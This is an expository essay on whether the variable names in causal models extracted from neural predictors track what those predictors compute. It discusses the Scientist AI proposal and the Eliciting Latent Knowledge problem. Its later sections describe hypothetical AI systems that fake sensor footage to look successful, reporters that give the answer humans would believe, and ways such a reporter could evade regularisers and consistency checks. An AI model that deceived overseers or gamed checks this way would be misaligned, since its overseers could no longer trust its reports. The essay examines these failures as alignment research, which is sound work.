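# Do the variable names in a causal model extracted from a predictor refer to what the predictor computes?

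## What an extracted causal model is and what its variable names claim

A predictor is a trained neural network that outputs probabilities or forecasts about some part of the world, such as whether a patient will survive pneumonia, which bird is in a photograph, or whether a customer will leave within a month. Such a network can be very accurate, but a person can't learn why it made a particular forecast just by inspecting its few billion parameters. One remedy is an extracted causal model, which is an explicit graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its makers offer it as an account of how the network's outputs arise.

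The nodes have names in ordinary language, such as "wing shape", "headache" or "user wellbeing". Readers rely on these names to interpret the graph, which would otherwise be a set of equations between x₁, x₂ and x₃. A person who names a node "user wellbeing" is claiming that the value the network computes at that point is a value of the users' wellbeing. That claim can be false even if every equation in the graph is correct.

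### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

The standard formal object here is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. As *Causality in the human niche* (2025) sets it out, the modeller first separates the variables that belong to the system from outside influences, which count as noise. Each variable in the system then gets one equation:

xᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, εᵢ)

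Paᵢ stands for the variable's parents, the variables with arrows into it, and εᵢ is its noise. The function fᵢ is its mechanism, the rule that computes its value from its parents and noise.

Suppose a company runs an app, and its predictor forecasts the probability that each of 1,000 users will stay another month. The extracted model has three variables. L is 1 for the 500 users who are on the app late at night and 0 for the rest. W, labeled "user wellbeing", is 1 for high and 0 for low. Its parent is L, and W is 1 for 50% of the late-night users and 80% of the rest. F is the forecast. Its parent is W, and it is 0.9 when W is 1 and 0.4 when W is 0. The predictor is deterministic, so the noise in the equation for W stands for everything about a user that the graph leaves out.

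An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value to see what changes downstream. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) defines the intervention do(W = 1) as replacing the equation for W with W = 1 and removing every arrow into W. This differs from observing that W is 1. In the example, W is 1 for 650 users, of whom 250 are late-night users, so observing W = 1 lowers the chance that a user is up late from 50% to about 38%. Setting W to 1 for everyone leaves that chance at 50%, because the intervention removes the arrow from L to W. It does change the forecast, which becomes 0.9 for everyone. Setting W to 0 would make the forecast 0.4, so the effect of W on the forecast is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

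When a causal model is extracted from a predictor, do(W = 1) can be read in two ways. An engineer can read it as an operation on the network, which means overwriting the internal value that the network computes and uses where the graph shows W, and watching the forecast. This doesn't require the node's name. A manager can read it as an operation on people, which means making users better off and expecting more of them to stay. That plan depends entirely on the name. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, points out that extracted models can contain physical variables, such as temperature or the amount of sea ice, and so can be read as candidate causal models of the physical world, separately from their tie to the network. He is reluctant to speak of causation inside the network, since software is an abstract object, and prefers to speak of counterfactual dependence,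 but the calculations are the same.

### Two ways of getting a named model

One way to extract a causal model is to train the predictor first, then fit a graph to it or read one out of it, and label the nodes.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, did this with a network that sorts photographs of birds into nine groups. The variable names came from the photographs' existing annotations, 312 yes-or-no labels each for features such as eye colour and wing shape. The researchers merged these into 26 attributes, added the network's output as another variable, and ran a causal discovery algorithm on them. The algorithm draws and removes arrows according to which variables are statistically independent given which others, and it allows for unmeasured common causes. The researchers specified in advance only that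 the output cannot cause the attributes. Across 50 resampled versions of the data, wing shape and wing pattern appeared most consistently as possible causes of the output.

This procedure never looked inside the network. The researchers count that as an advantage, since an auditor can use the method on a proprietary system with access only to its predictions. They also acknowledge that the network computes its output from pixels, not attributes, and call their graph "an intentionally coarse approximation" to the real process. They hope that an accurate bird classifier internally tracks something roughly like wing shape. In the type of graph they use, an arrow from "wing shape" to the output means that wing shape is somewhere upstream of the output, and there may be any number of unnamed quantities in between.

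The predictor can also do the labelling itself. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, had large language models classify texts, for instance patients' descriptions of their symptoms as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Each model then used small batches of examples to propose concepts that separate the classes it had assigned. It annotated every text with a state for each concept, recording which diagnoses the concept seemed to support in that text. To add more data, it rewrote texts to change one concept while keeping the others as constant as possible. The procedure kept a rewrite only if the model's own annotation showed the intended change. A causal discovery algorithm then built a graph from the annotations.

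To check the graphs, the researchers tested whether a node's parents predict it better than other sets of concepts do. For Gemini-2-Flash on the diagnosis task, the parents predicted the model's output with 67% accuracy, against 61% for the average alternative and 33% for chance. This seems to me to be evidence that the annotations depend on one another, and on the output, in roughly the way drawn. That is a narrower claim than the paper's, which presents the graph as reflecting the model's internal reasoning.

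The accuracy scores apply to the annotations and don't show what the network computes, because no step compares an annotation with the network's activations. The language model that writes the annotations also proposes the concepts, writes the altered texts and judges them. If its annotations for "sensitivity to light" actually tracked mentions of brightness, every stage would share the mistake. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge part of this among their limitations, noting that a language model may not assess its own work faithfully and that errors can propagate.

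*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) learns a graph over internal features of the language model GPT-2 Medium. The features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. Meherab and colleagues then intervened on features chosen using the graph and measured how much changed downstream. Their score was 5.65, against 1.03 for a random baseline. The nodes in this graph are quantities inside the model, which is a real improvement over fitting a graph to annotations. But someone still has to name each feature, and the size of its effect is the same whatever name they choose. Sani and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they start with trustworthy names that may not match any quantity the predictor computes.

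The other way to get a named model is to have the predictor reason from the start over variables that are themselves sentences, so that no labels have to be added afterwards. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, specify such a system, which they call the Scientist AI. Each valid sentence has a variable that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid sentence, but "Hello!" is not, because it asserts nothing. As in the causal models already described, each variable has a finite set of parents, some noise variables and a mechanism that computes its value. There are infinitely many sentences, so the model can't be written out as a list, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as a program that takes a variable and returns its mechanism.

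In this design the sentence identifies the variable. For the mathematical object, that name can't be wrong, because the modeller stipulates what a value of 1 means. But the trained network receives a string of words and returns a probability, and whether that probability concerns the state of affairs the words describe depends on what training produced. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that linguistic competence alone does not guarantee that such a variable "has the intended denotation", though they give reasons to expect that it will.

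### What a name depends on

A node's name is right only if three separate links hold. The wording link connects the name to the concept a reader forms on seeing it. The node link connects the node to an internal quantity of the network. The world link connects that quantity to something outside the network. When the name is right, that outside thing is what the reader has in mind.

The wording link can fail even when nothing is wrong with the network. A psychiatrist may read "user wellbeing" as the absence of depressive symptoms, while a product manager may read it as satisfaction with the app. Neither can tell from the name whether the node concerns this afternoon or the past year. A subtler case is the node called "Effusion" in Sani and colleagues' graph for a pneumonia detector that reads X-rays. Readers will take the name to mean fluid around the lungs, but Sani and colleagues set the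 variable by mining the text of radiologists' reports, giving it a value of 1 if the report lists effusion and 0 otherwise. The node therefore records whether a radiologist reported effusion. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it matters for an image on which the radiologist missed the fluid.

The node link has drawn the most technical attention. In *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) write that causal explanations in human terms are "easy to come by, but difficult to trust", because a readable explanation may have nothing to do with the details of the network. They are referring to popular tools that fit a simple model to a network's inputs and outputs. Such a tool gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but have quite different internals, so the explanation cannot describe the internals of either.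 Finding a concept in the activations is not enough, since a small classifier may read the concept off a layer even though the network never uses it. A stronger check is to change the internal quantity, for instance by swapping in its value from another input, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

A graph can pass that check and still mislead about the world. Buijsman gives the example of a predictor of death from pneumonia that learned from hospital records in which patients with asthma died less often because they received additional treatment. A causal model extracted from this predictor will show asthma lowering the risk of death. That is accurate about the predictor, since adding asthma to a patient's record lowers the predicted risk, but dangerously wrong about patients. The error in this case is in an arrow rather than in the name "asthma", but names can also be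 right about the network and wrong about the world, or the reverse.

### The wellbeing example

In the earlier example of the app with 1,000 users, each user's actual wellbeing is either high or low, and each user reports it as high or low in a monthly check-in. The report matches actual wellbeing for 950 users and differs for the other 50, most of whom tick "fine" when they are not. The predictor computes the reported wellbeing, but the node is labelled "user wellbeing".

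The wording link holds if the reader and the person who chose the label mean the same thing by "wellbeing". The node link also holds: when an engineer overwrites the internal quantity, the forecast jumps from 0.4 to 0.9, as the graph predicts. The world link fails because the internal quantity is firmly connected to the report of wellbeing, not to wellbeing itself. Changing the label to "reported wellbeing" would repair the graph, but only for someone who already knew what the internal quantity was connected to.

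A reader of the graph is unlikely to discover that the label is wrong. The arrows and any numbers would be the same under the correct label, because the equations in a structural causal model don't depend on what the variables are called. The arrows also make sense under either label. Late nights plausibly lower both wellbeing and reported wellbeing, and people who feel well tend to stay, as do people who say they feel well. If a suspicious reader picked 20 users at random and found out how they were really doing, there is slightly more than a one in three chance that all 20 would match the node. If one didn't, the reader would naturally conclude that the predictor is right about 95% of the time, which is a good result for most forecasting systems.

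Now suppose the company offers a discount to anyone who ticks "great". More unhappy users tick it, and the number of users whose report matches their wellbeing falls from 950 to 600, so the label is now wrong for 400 users. The network has not changed. The internal quantity still equals the report for all 1,000 users, and it affects the forecast through the same path as before. The label's original 95% accuracy depended on how candid users were before the discount, and the graph contains no information about that.

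The name "user wellbeing" most affects how the manager reads do(W = 1). The graph gives this variable an effect of 0.5 on the forecast, but the forecast responds to the wellbeing that users report. A user whose life improves but who still reports low wellbeing keeps a forecast of 0.4, while a user who takes the discount and ticks "great" goes up to 0.9 without being any better off. A manager who trusts the name will therefore be wrong to expect that making unhappy users happier raises their forecasts by 0.5. If the company used the variable as a target, the fastest way to improve its figures would be to pay users to report high wellbeing.

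Reported wellbeing is a proxy for wellbeing here, so more data of the same kind only makes the predictor more accurate about the report. If the report were a noisy estimate instead, more data would bring the estimate closer to wellbeing. In the original 1,000 users, 50 mismatches would look much the same in either case.

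## The view that shared language keeps names on their ordinary meaning

A monthly check-in can't separate wellbeing from reported wellbeing, but people also discuss wellbeing elsewhere, as when doctors write notes or friends remark that someone is doing badly even though she says she is fine. If a predictor has to use a single variable for "she is doing well" in all of this text, setting that variable to her check-in answers works poorly, because those answers don't fit the rest of the text. On this view, shared language makes variable names keep their ordinary meaning, at least in a predictor that reasons in sentences.

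The most developed version of the idea is the Scientist AI, whose variables are sentences. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it without equations in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, as a system that pursues no goals of its own. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions. They wanted it to explain what people say and do instead of imitating them. Bengio and colleagues formalized the proposal a year later in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and gave their reasons for expecting the variables to mean what their names ordinarily mean.

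### From a sentence to a probability

Raw text contains many lies and mistakes, so the Scientist AI can't treat every sentence as true. The first step in the design rewrites the training data as two kinds of record. A factual observation gives a measured value, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act states that a particular source said something, with the venue and date.

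Most text becomes a communication act, a record that someone said something. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This record is true because the society did say so. The claim about the Earth becomes a separate hypothesis, which should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

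In the app example, "User 212 ticked 'fine' in the March check-in" is a communication act. "User 212 was doing well in March" is a different sentence with its own variable. That variable is latent, meaning no record gives its value and the system has to infer it. Bengio and colleagues treat people's thoughts and intentions as latent, and wellbeing seems to be latent too.

The trained network, called the Predictor, takes a sentence and some context and returns the probability that the sentence is true. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, which starts from a prior that gives shorter causal models exponentially more weight and reweights each model by how well it explains the records. The Predictor can answer a query directly or use the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes latent statements relevant to the query. When it uses the Explainer, the Predictor samples truth values for those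 statements, computes an answer for each sample and averages the answers.

When a query involves someone asserting x, the Explainer must include x itself among the latent statements it proposes. It might explain User 212's tick by a discount or a wish to seem cheerful, but it must also include "User 212 was doing well in March". The Predictor must then give that sentence a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the sentence helps explain the tick. Without this requirement, a network trained mostly on communication acts might learn to predict what people say but get almost no training in judging whether it is true.

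The Predictor should assign different probabilities to the two sentences. Of the original 1,000 users, 650 reported high wellbeing by ticking "fine". Suppose 40 of the 50 mismatched users are unwell people who ticked "fine". Then 610 of the 650 are doing well. Given only that a user ticked "fine", the Predictor should assign a probability of about 94% to the user doing well and 100% to the user having ticked "fine". If it assigned 100% to both, it would be using "doing well" to mean that the user ticked "fine".

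In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says this split lets users ask what the system believes instead of what a human would say. He expects that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

### Why a hidden meaning should be costly

Giving the two sentences separate variables lets them have different values, but it doesn't determine what the second variable tracks. For that, Bengio and colleagues rely on an argument they call semantic anchoring. The words "User 212 was doing well" name the latent variable and also appear in the claims people make. The variable therefore has to help explain paraphrases and translations of the sentence, statements that follow from it or contradict it, relevant measurements, and reports by different people at different times. A single shared representation is the most efficient way to compress all of this.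 If the variable had a different, hidden meaning, the model would need a longer description, and it would have to predict the records well enough to offset the added length.

This argument is more convincing against some rival meanings than against others. It works very well against rivals like "doing well, except on Tuesdays, when it means that the user's phone is charged". If "doing well" meant that, the model would have to include the exception, which would make it longer and its predictions worse.

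The argument also works against a much simpler rival, "someone said that the user is doing well". User 212 may say that she is fine while her sister says that she isn't. Both statements can be on record, though they can't both be true. Bengio and colleagues point out that facts, unlike assertions, constrain one another in this way, so a network that treated every assertion as a fact would soon become inconsistent.

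Bengio and colleagues also expect facts to make explanations more compact. Suppose there are ten sources of information about a user, including the check-in, a friend's messages and a sleep log. A model with a variable for wellbeing can connect it to all the sources with ten arrows, while a model without one must connect the sources directly to one another, which can take up to 45. This kind of reasoning is behind an assumption they call factual latent dominance, which states that, with enough data, the causal models with the most posterior weight will typically include latent facts that explain much of the data. They add that the state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, so the facts tend to be upstream of what people say.

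Even if this assumption is true, the name could be wrong. Suppose all ten sources are things users say about themselves. The best single explanation for them might be how well each user wants to appear. Like wellbeing, this desire is a fact about the world, is upstream of what users say, and needs only ten arrows. It would even pass most of the language checks, because a person who wants to appear well will say she is well in any wording and will avoid contradicting herself. Anchoring can distinguish this desire from wellbeing only if some sources respond to wellbeing other than through what users say about themselves, as a sleep log or an observant friend's report might.

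Bengio and colleagues need a second assumption to show that a statement refers to the right latent fact and not just to some latent fact. They assume that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will have "semantic coverage" of the statements that matter, which roughly means that the intended reading remains among the possible ones. They cite as partial evidence that existing language models clearly understand a lot of language. They argue that a well-trained Scientist AI would be at least as capable, since in principle one could recover ordinary next-word predictions from it. They also expect the meanings of new sentences to follow from the meanings of familiar parts.

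They concede that skill with language isn't enough for this. A network could paraphrase "she is doing well" perfectly and still base its probability for User 212 on the check-in alone. Their definition of an accurate Predictor includes semantic coverage, so their case for its accuracy depends on assuming that coverage as well as on their proofs. They acknowledge this and propose testing the assumption, for instance with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim.

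### How much data it takes to correct a name

The description-length argument is easier to judge with numbers. The ones below are illustrative and do not come from Bengio and colleagues.

Take two causal models that differ only in what "the user is doing well" stands for. In one it stands for wellbeing, and in the other for the report. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit of length, then after any number of records

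log₂ (odds of wellbeing over report) = length of report model − length of wellbeing model + Σ log₂ [P(record | wellbeing model) / P(record | report model)]

Suppose the report model is 10 bits shorter than the wellbeing model. This is plausible because the system already has a variable for the report and needs little extra code to give it a second name, while wellbeing needs its own mechanism. The report model then starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as the wellbeing model.

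Only contrast cases can change these odds, because the two models predict the same thing whenever wellbeing and the report agree. If each contrast case favours the wellbeing model 2 to 1, ten of them bring the odds to even. At the example's mismatch rate of 5%, finding ten takes about 200 records. Reaching 99% confidence in the wellbeing model takes 17 contrast cases, or about 340 records.

These numbers are tiny by the standards of modern training data, which is the best reason to take the view seriously. The initial odds in favor of a proxy grow exponentially with the number of bits it saves, but the data needed to overcome them grow only linearly. A proxy that was 100 bits shorter would start with odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 in its favor, yet 100 contrast cases, or about 2,000 records, would be enough to make the odds even.

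However, the calculation assumes that the data show every difference between a user's wellbeing and their report. The app's own data show none, because the check-in is the only information about how anyone feels. If a clinician also interviews one user in 50, a contrast case appears in one record in 1,000, so it takes 10,000 records to collect ten. Without interviews, every term in the sum is zero, so the report model is still 1,024 times more likely after a million records and the name stays uncorrected.

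Contrast cases can also shift the odds toward the wrong model. If the clinician copies her notes from the check-in, they will match the report even for users who are secretly miserable. Each of those notes then counts as evidence for the report model, so collecting more of them increases confidence in the wrong answer.

Bengio and colleagues require that, as the dataset grows, it come to contain as much information about the true causal model as all the observable variables together could provide. Meeting this condition would deal with a missing interview, since someone could in principle carry one out. It would not separate two models that agree about everything observable, because the odds between them would stay at their prior value however much data was collected. Whoever collects the data has to meet the condition, and the app company hasn't done so.

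More compute can't guarantee that names keep their ordinary meaning either. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a Scientist AI gets safer and more accurate with more compute, because its training objective has a single best solution and more compute brings the network closer to it. That solution is the posterior, so if the posterior gives 1,024 to 1 odds that "doing well" stands for the report, a perfectly trained Predictor will give the same mistaken odds.

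The same is true of honesty, which in this framework means stating the posterior's probabilities regardless of their effects. A completely honest Predictor could answer every question about wellbeing with information about check-ins.

### When the anchor is weak

The definition of semantic coverage allows some ambiguity. The Predictor doesn't have to settle on the intended reading, but it must not confidently rule that reading out unless that follows deductively from the data. Any remaining ambiguity should show up as uncertainty in its answers.

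Suppose User 212 ticks "fine" but sleeps three hours a night, and the probability that she is doing well is really 20%. If "doing well" stands for the report, the answer is 100%. A Predictor that gives the two readings equal weight will answer 60%, which is low enough for the manager to notice that something is off. With the 1,024 to 1 odds from the earlier calculation, it will answer 99.9%, and the manager will get no such warning. The preference for short descriptions, rather than any deduction, all but ruled out the intended reading. This happened because the data contained no contrast cases, which is when a warning would be most useful. So the prior and the data don't guarantee semantic coverage, and semantic anchoring gives no other reason to expect it when a rival reading is shorter and never contradicted.

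Some ambiguity comes from the words themselves, and a larger corpus can't remove it. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove an upper limit on how often any system can recover what a speaker means from the words alone. They split the uncertainty that remains after someone hears the words into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

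M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance and C is the context. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even if the listener knew the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would resolve. Suppose a phrase has five possible meanings and the words alone leave one bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. By the paper's bound, no system can pick the intended meaning more than about 83% of the time, even after training on unlimited text.

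This result partly supports the Scientist AI's design, since recording the source, venue and date of each statement supplies some of the missing context. The result also concerns what speakers intend, which is a different question from what makes a sentence true. But the manager who asks about "user wellbeing" also has an intended meaning, and if she doesn't say whether she means this afternoon or the past year, the network may be unable to determine which.

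There may be no definite answer to whether a user is doing well. Two psychologists could agree about her sleep, mood and friendships and still disagree about her wellbeing because they value different things. Bengio and colleagues restrict their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false, and would record "Red is the best color" as a fact about the person who said it. A variable called "user wellbeing" may need similar treatment, or at least a definition of what counts as wellbeing.

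Bengio and colleagues, whose main concern is safety, also argue that if anchoring fails, the drift in meaning is dangerous only if it is coordinated in a way that leads to harm. They consider isolated misunderstandings no worse than isolated wrong predictions. The system's guardrail blocks an output when the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm by too much. The Predictor's uncertainty about what a sentence means should also make the guardrail more cautious.

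They use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how unlikely coordination is. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

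Independence matters because a single misnamed variable can cause many errors. Suppose the Predictor's variable for "severe mental-health harm" actually tracks whether users say they have been harmed. A chatbot that leaves people isolated but grateful will then pass the guardrail repeatedly. All 10,000 errors follow from the same mistake about the name, so the chance of them all occurring is at least as high as the chance of that mistake.

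Their safety theorem might not count this system as dangerous. It measures danger by the posterior probability of harm, so if "harm" has the wrong meaning in the posterior, the theorem's measure of danger has the same error. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic collapse of meaning could be dangerous, and that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

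### What the evidence shows so far

The argument also depends on training favouring short, unified explanations. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for this effect by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every error his generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

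When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, so it had partly filtered them out. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. When the errors came from one false rule, applied to every problem of a given type, models of all four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so they did not favor the truth over a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to differences in the length of the solutions.

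He also tested description length more directly, with a false rule that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If training penalised longer rules, the score should have risen with the number of constants, but for the largest model in this test it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. The 55.6% is an exception to his main result, because a single consistent rule did somewhat worse there, which he can't fully explain. Krestnikov concludes that compression motivated his experiments but that they didn't establish it as the mechanism.

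Reported wellbeing is much more like the consistent false rule than like random error, because it is regular, easy to learn and internally consistent. But Krestnikov's experiments are limited evidence about the Scientist AI. The models were small and learned by ordinary next-token prediction, with no records of who had said what, and their errors were wrong answers to maths problems, not wrong meanings for words. Bengio and colleagues would instead train on an objective whose only optimum is the posterior. Still, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that ordinary training on text already provides the pressure that semantic anchoring needs.

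Bengio and colleagues report no experiments of their own and leave tests of their assumptions about meaning to future work. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and mentions experiments that could test those assumptions. As of early October 2026, no preprint appears to describe a working version of the Predictor.

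Bengio and colleagues accept that, even in a working version, the network could encode beliefs in a non-verbal form that never reaches the Explainer. They therefore claim only a partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it internally represents. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution, but this doesn't establish that the variable names are reliable. The network might estimate User 212's wellbeing very accurately in its activations and use that estimate to predict her sleep, while the variable called "User 212 is doing well" still follows the check-in.

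## The view that human judgements cannot settle what a name picks out

Training a network to match human judgements may not fix a misnamed variable, because the network can match every judgement by computing what a human would conclude from the evidence. Suppose the variable "User 212 is doing well" follows her check-in instead of her condition. The company could ask human reviewers how each user is doing and train the network until its answers match theirs. If the network matched them by computing what the reviewers would conclude, the name would pick out an opinion about the user instead of her condition.

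Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked out this objection for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wanted a way to train a model to report the information it contains, including information about things that people can't observe.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system does it. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good. The system learns to predict their judgements, searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good.

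Some of these sequences don't protect the diamond. The system might replace it with a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond on its pedestal. The predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it couldn't predict the footage so accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays accurate on harder ones.

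To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a graph in which every variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents. The two nets share the actions and the footage but have different variables in between. The humans' net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for what is at each point in space, and no node for the diamond.

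A direct translator computes the human's nodes from the predictor's nodes. To determine the diamond's location, it goes through the points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the human's options that point falls under. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, then uses the human's net to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

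| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the vault?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief puts up a crooked screen and takes it | The diamond, on an obvious screen | No | No |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |
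| A thief puts up a perfect screen but leaves the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |

The reporters disagree only when the thief puts up a perfect screen and takes the diamond. The footage then looks the same as when nobody touches the diamond, so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases. Tampering alone doesn't make the reporters disagree, because a viewer who sees a picture of a diamond that is still there is right by luck.

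People can confidently label only the cases without a perfect screen, and adding more of these labels never favours the direct translator. If people label 10,000 such cases correctly, both reporters match every label. If they mislabel 100 of them in a predictable way, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,900.

### Why this is a problem about names

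The reporter's answer is the value of a variable that people would naturally name "the diamond is in the vault". That name is right if training produced a direct translator. If training produced a human simulator, the accurate name would be "a person who saw this footage would conclude that the diamond is in the vault". In the app example, the reviewers' verdicts correspond to the labels, and a user who hides her depression well corresponds to the perfect screen.

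This failure can occur even when the words are clear and the predictor knows the answer. Christiano and colleagues count a case as a counterexample to a training method only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. They don't define knowledge formally, but one sign of it they list is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions for that reason. A predictor could therefore have a good concept of a diamond, based on everything people have written about diamonds, without the reporter using it.

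Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two results about this situation. They model an agent that answers questions and an evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess. An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions is an "evaluation simulator", their more general term for a human simulator.

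The other result covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable agents may then still produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this, so it shows only that we can't be certain the agent will be honest. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the agent share the same variables and that every question unambiguously refers to one of them. So even if we stipulate what the words in a question refer to, human feedback doesn't determine what the answers track. The theorem doesn't rule out training methods that favour the direct translator for some reason other than its score.

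### Improving the labels

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get labels that a human simulator would fail to match. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 vulnerabilities in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the label wrong.

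A reporter that simulates a more diligent observer, who checks all 100, will get it right. But it is still a human simulator, so it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

People could use AI assistants to learn the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but they still worry about how much compute this would take. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may produce some knowledge with far less compute than anything resembling science would need. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. With similar amounts of compute, the predictor could therefore model attacks that people with assistants don't know about. The reporter could then simulate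 the best-informed people available and still miss those attacks.

A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches for the changes to the human's own net that would make its predictions most accurate. People would then use the changed net to answer questions. But the best net for prediction might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, so someone using it could predict the footage accurately and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault. Christiano and colleagues focus most of their report on this problem, which is an ontology mismatch. They claim that a reliable method should work even if real predictors have this problem, not that real predictors must have it.

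In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center guesses that better data can't solve the problem and suspects that training must also reward or penalise the reporter's internal structure.

### Penalising the human simulator

When two reporters match the labels equally well, a regulariser can be used to choose between them. A regulariser is an extra term in the training objective that penalises some property of a reporter, such as its length. Penalising length seems promising because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary.

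The counterexample is a very large predictor. Suppose a human simulator takes a million bits to write down. A direct translator for a modest predictor might take 100,000 bits, so the penalty would favour the translator. But if the predictor represents a room as physical fields, a direct translator might need 10 million bits to work out whether the diamond is there. The human simulator still takes a million bits, because people's concepts haven't changed, so the penalty now favours the simulator.

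Penalising computation time runs into a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They also leave open the possibility that someone could find training questions that are hard to answer by simulating human reasoning.

Another regulariser penalises a reporter for depending on things the predictor computes late, such as the camera footage, which comes last. A direct translator could answer earlier, as soon as the predictor had worked out that a robber takes the diamond. But suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that no viewer will believe the diamond is gone. A reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by answering "yes" as soon as it finds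 either that the diamond will stay or that people will think it has stayed.

Other regularisers rely on behaviour that only a direct translator should show. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, so altering the predictor's net should turn the translator's answers into gibberish. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it should work with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that do so, but a human simulator could first check that it has the expected predictor and give nonsense answers if it doesn't. That check can take little computation even for an enormous predictor, provided the predictor has a short description, such as a few physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms.

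People could also compare answers across inputs. If a reporter reports a theft behind a crooked screen but none behind a slightly better screen, it may be describing what people can see. But a reporter could adjust its answers to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this would sometimes be easier than translating, though they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

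The Alignment Research Center's contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main types and a counterexample to each. One popular idea was to reward varied answers, because a human simulator must give the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while a direct translator's answers also depend on what happened off camera.

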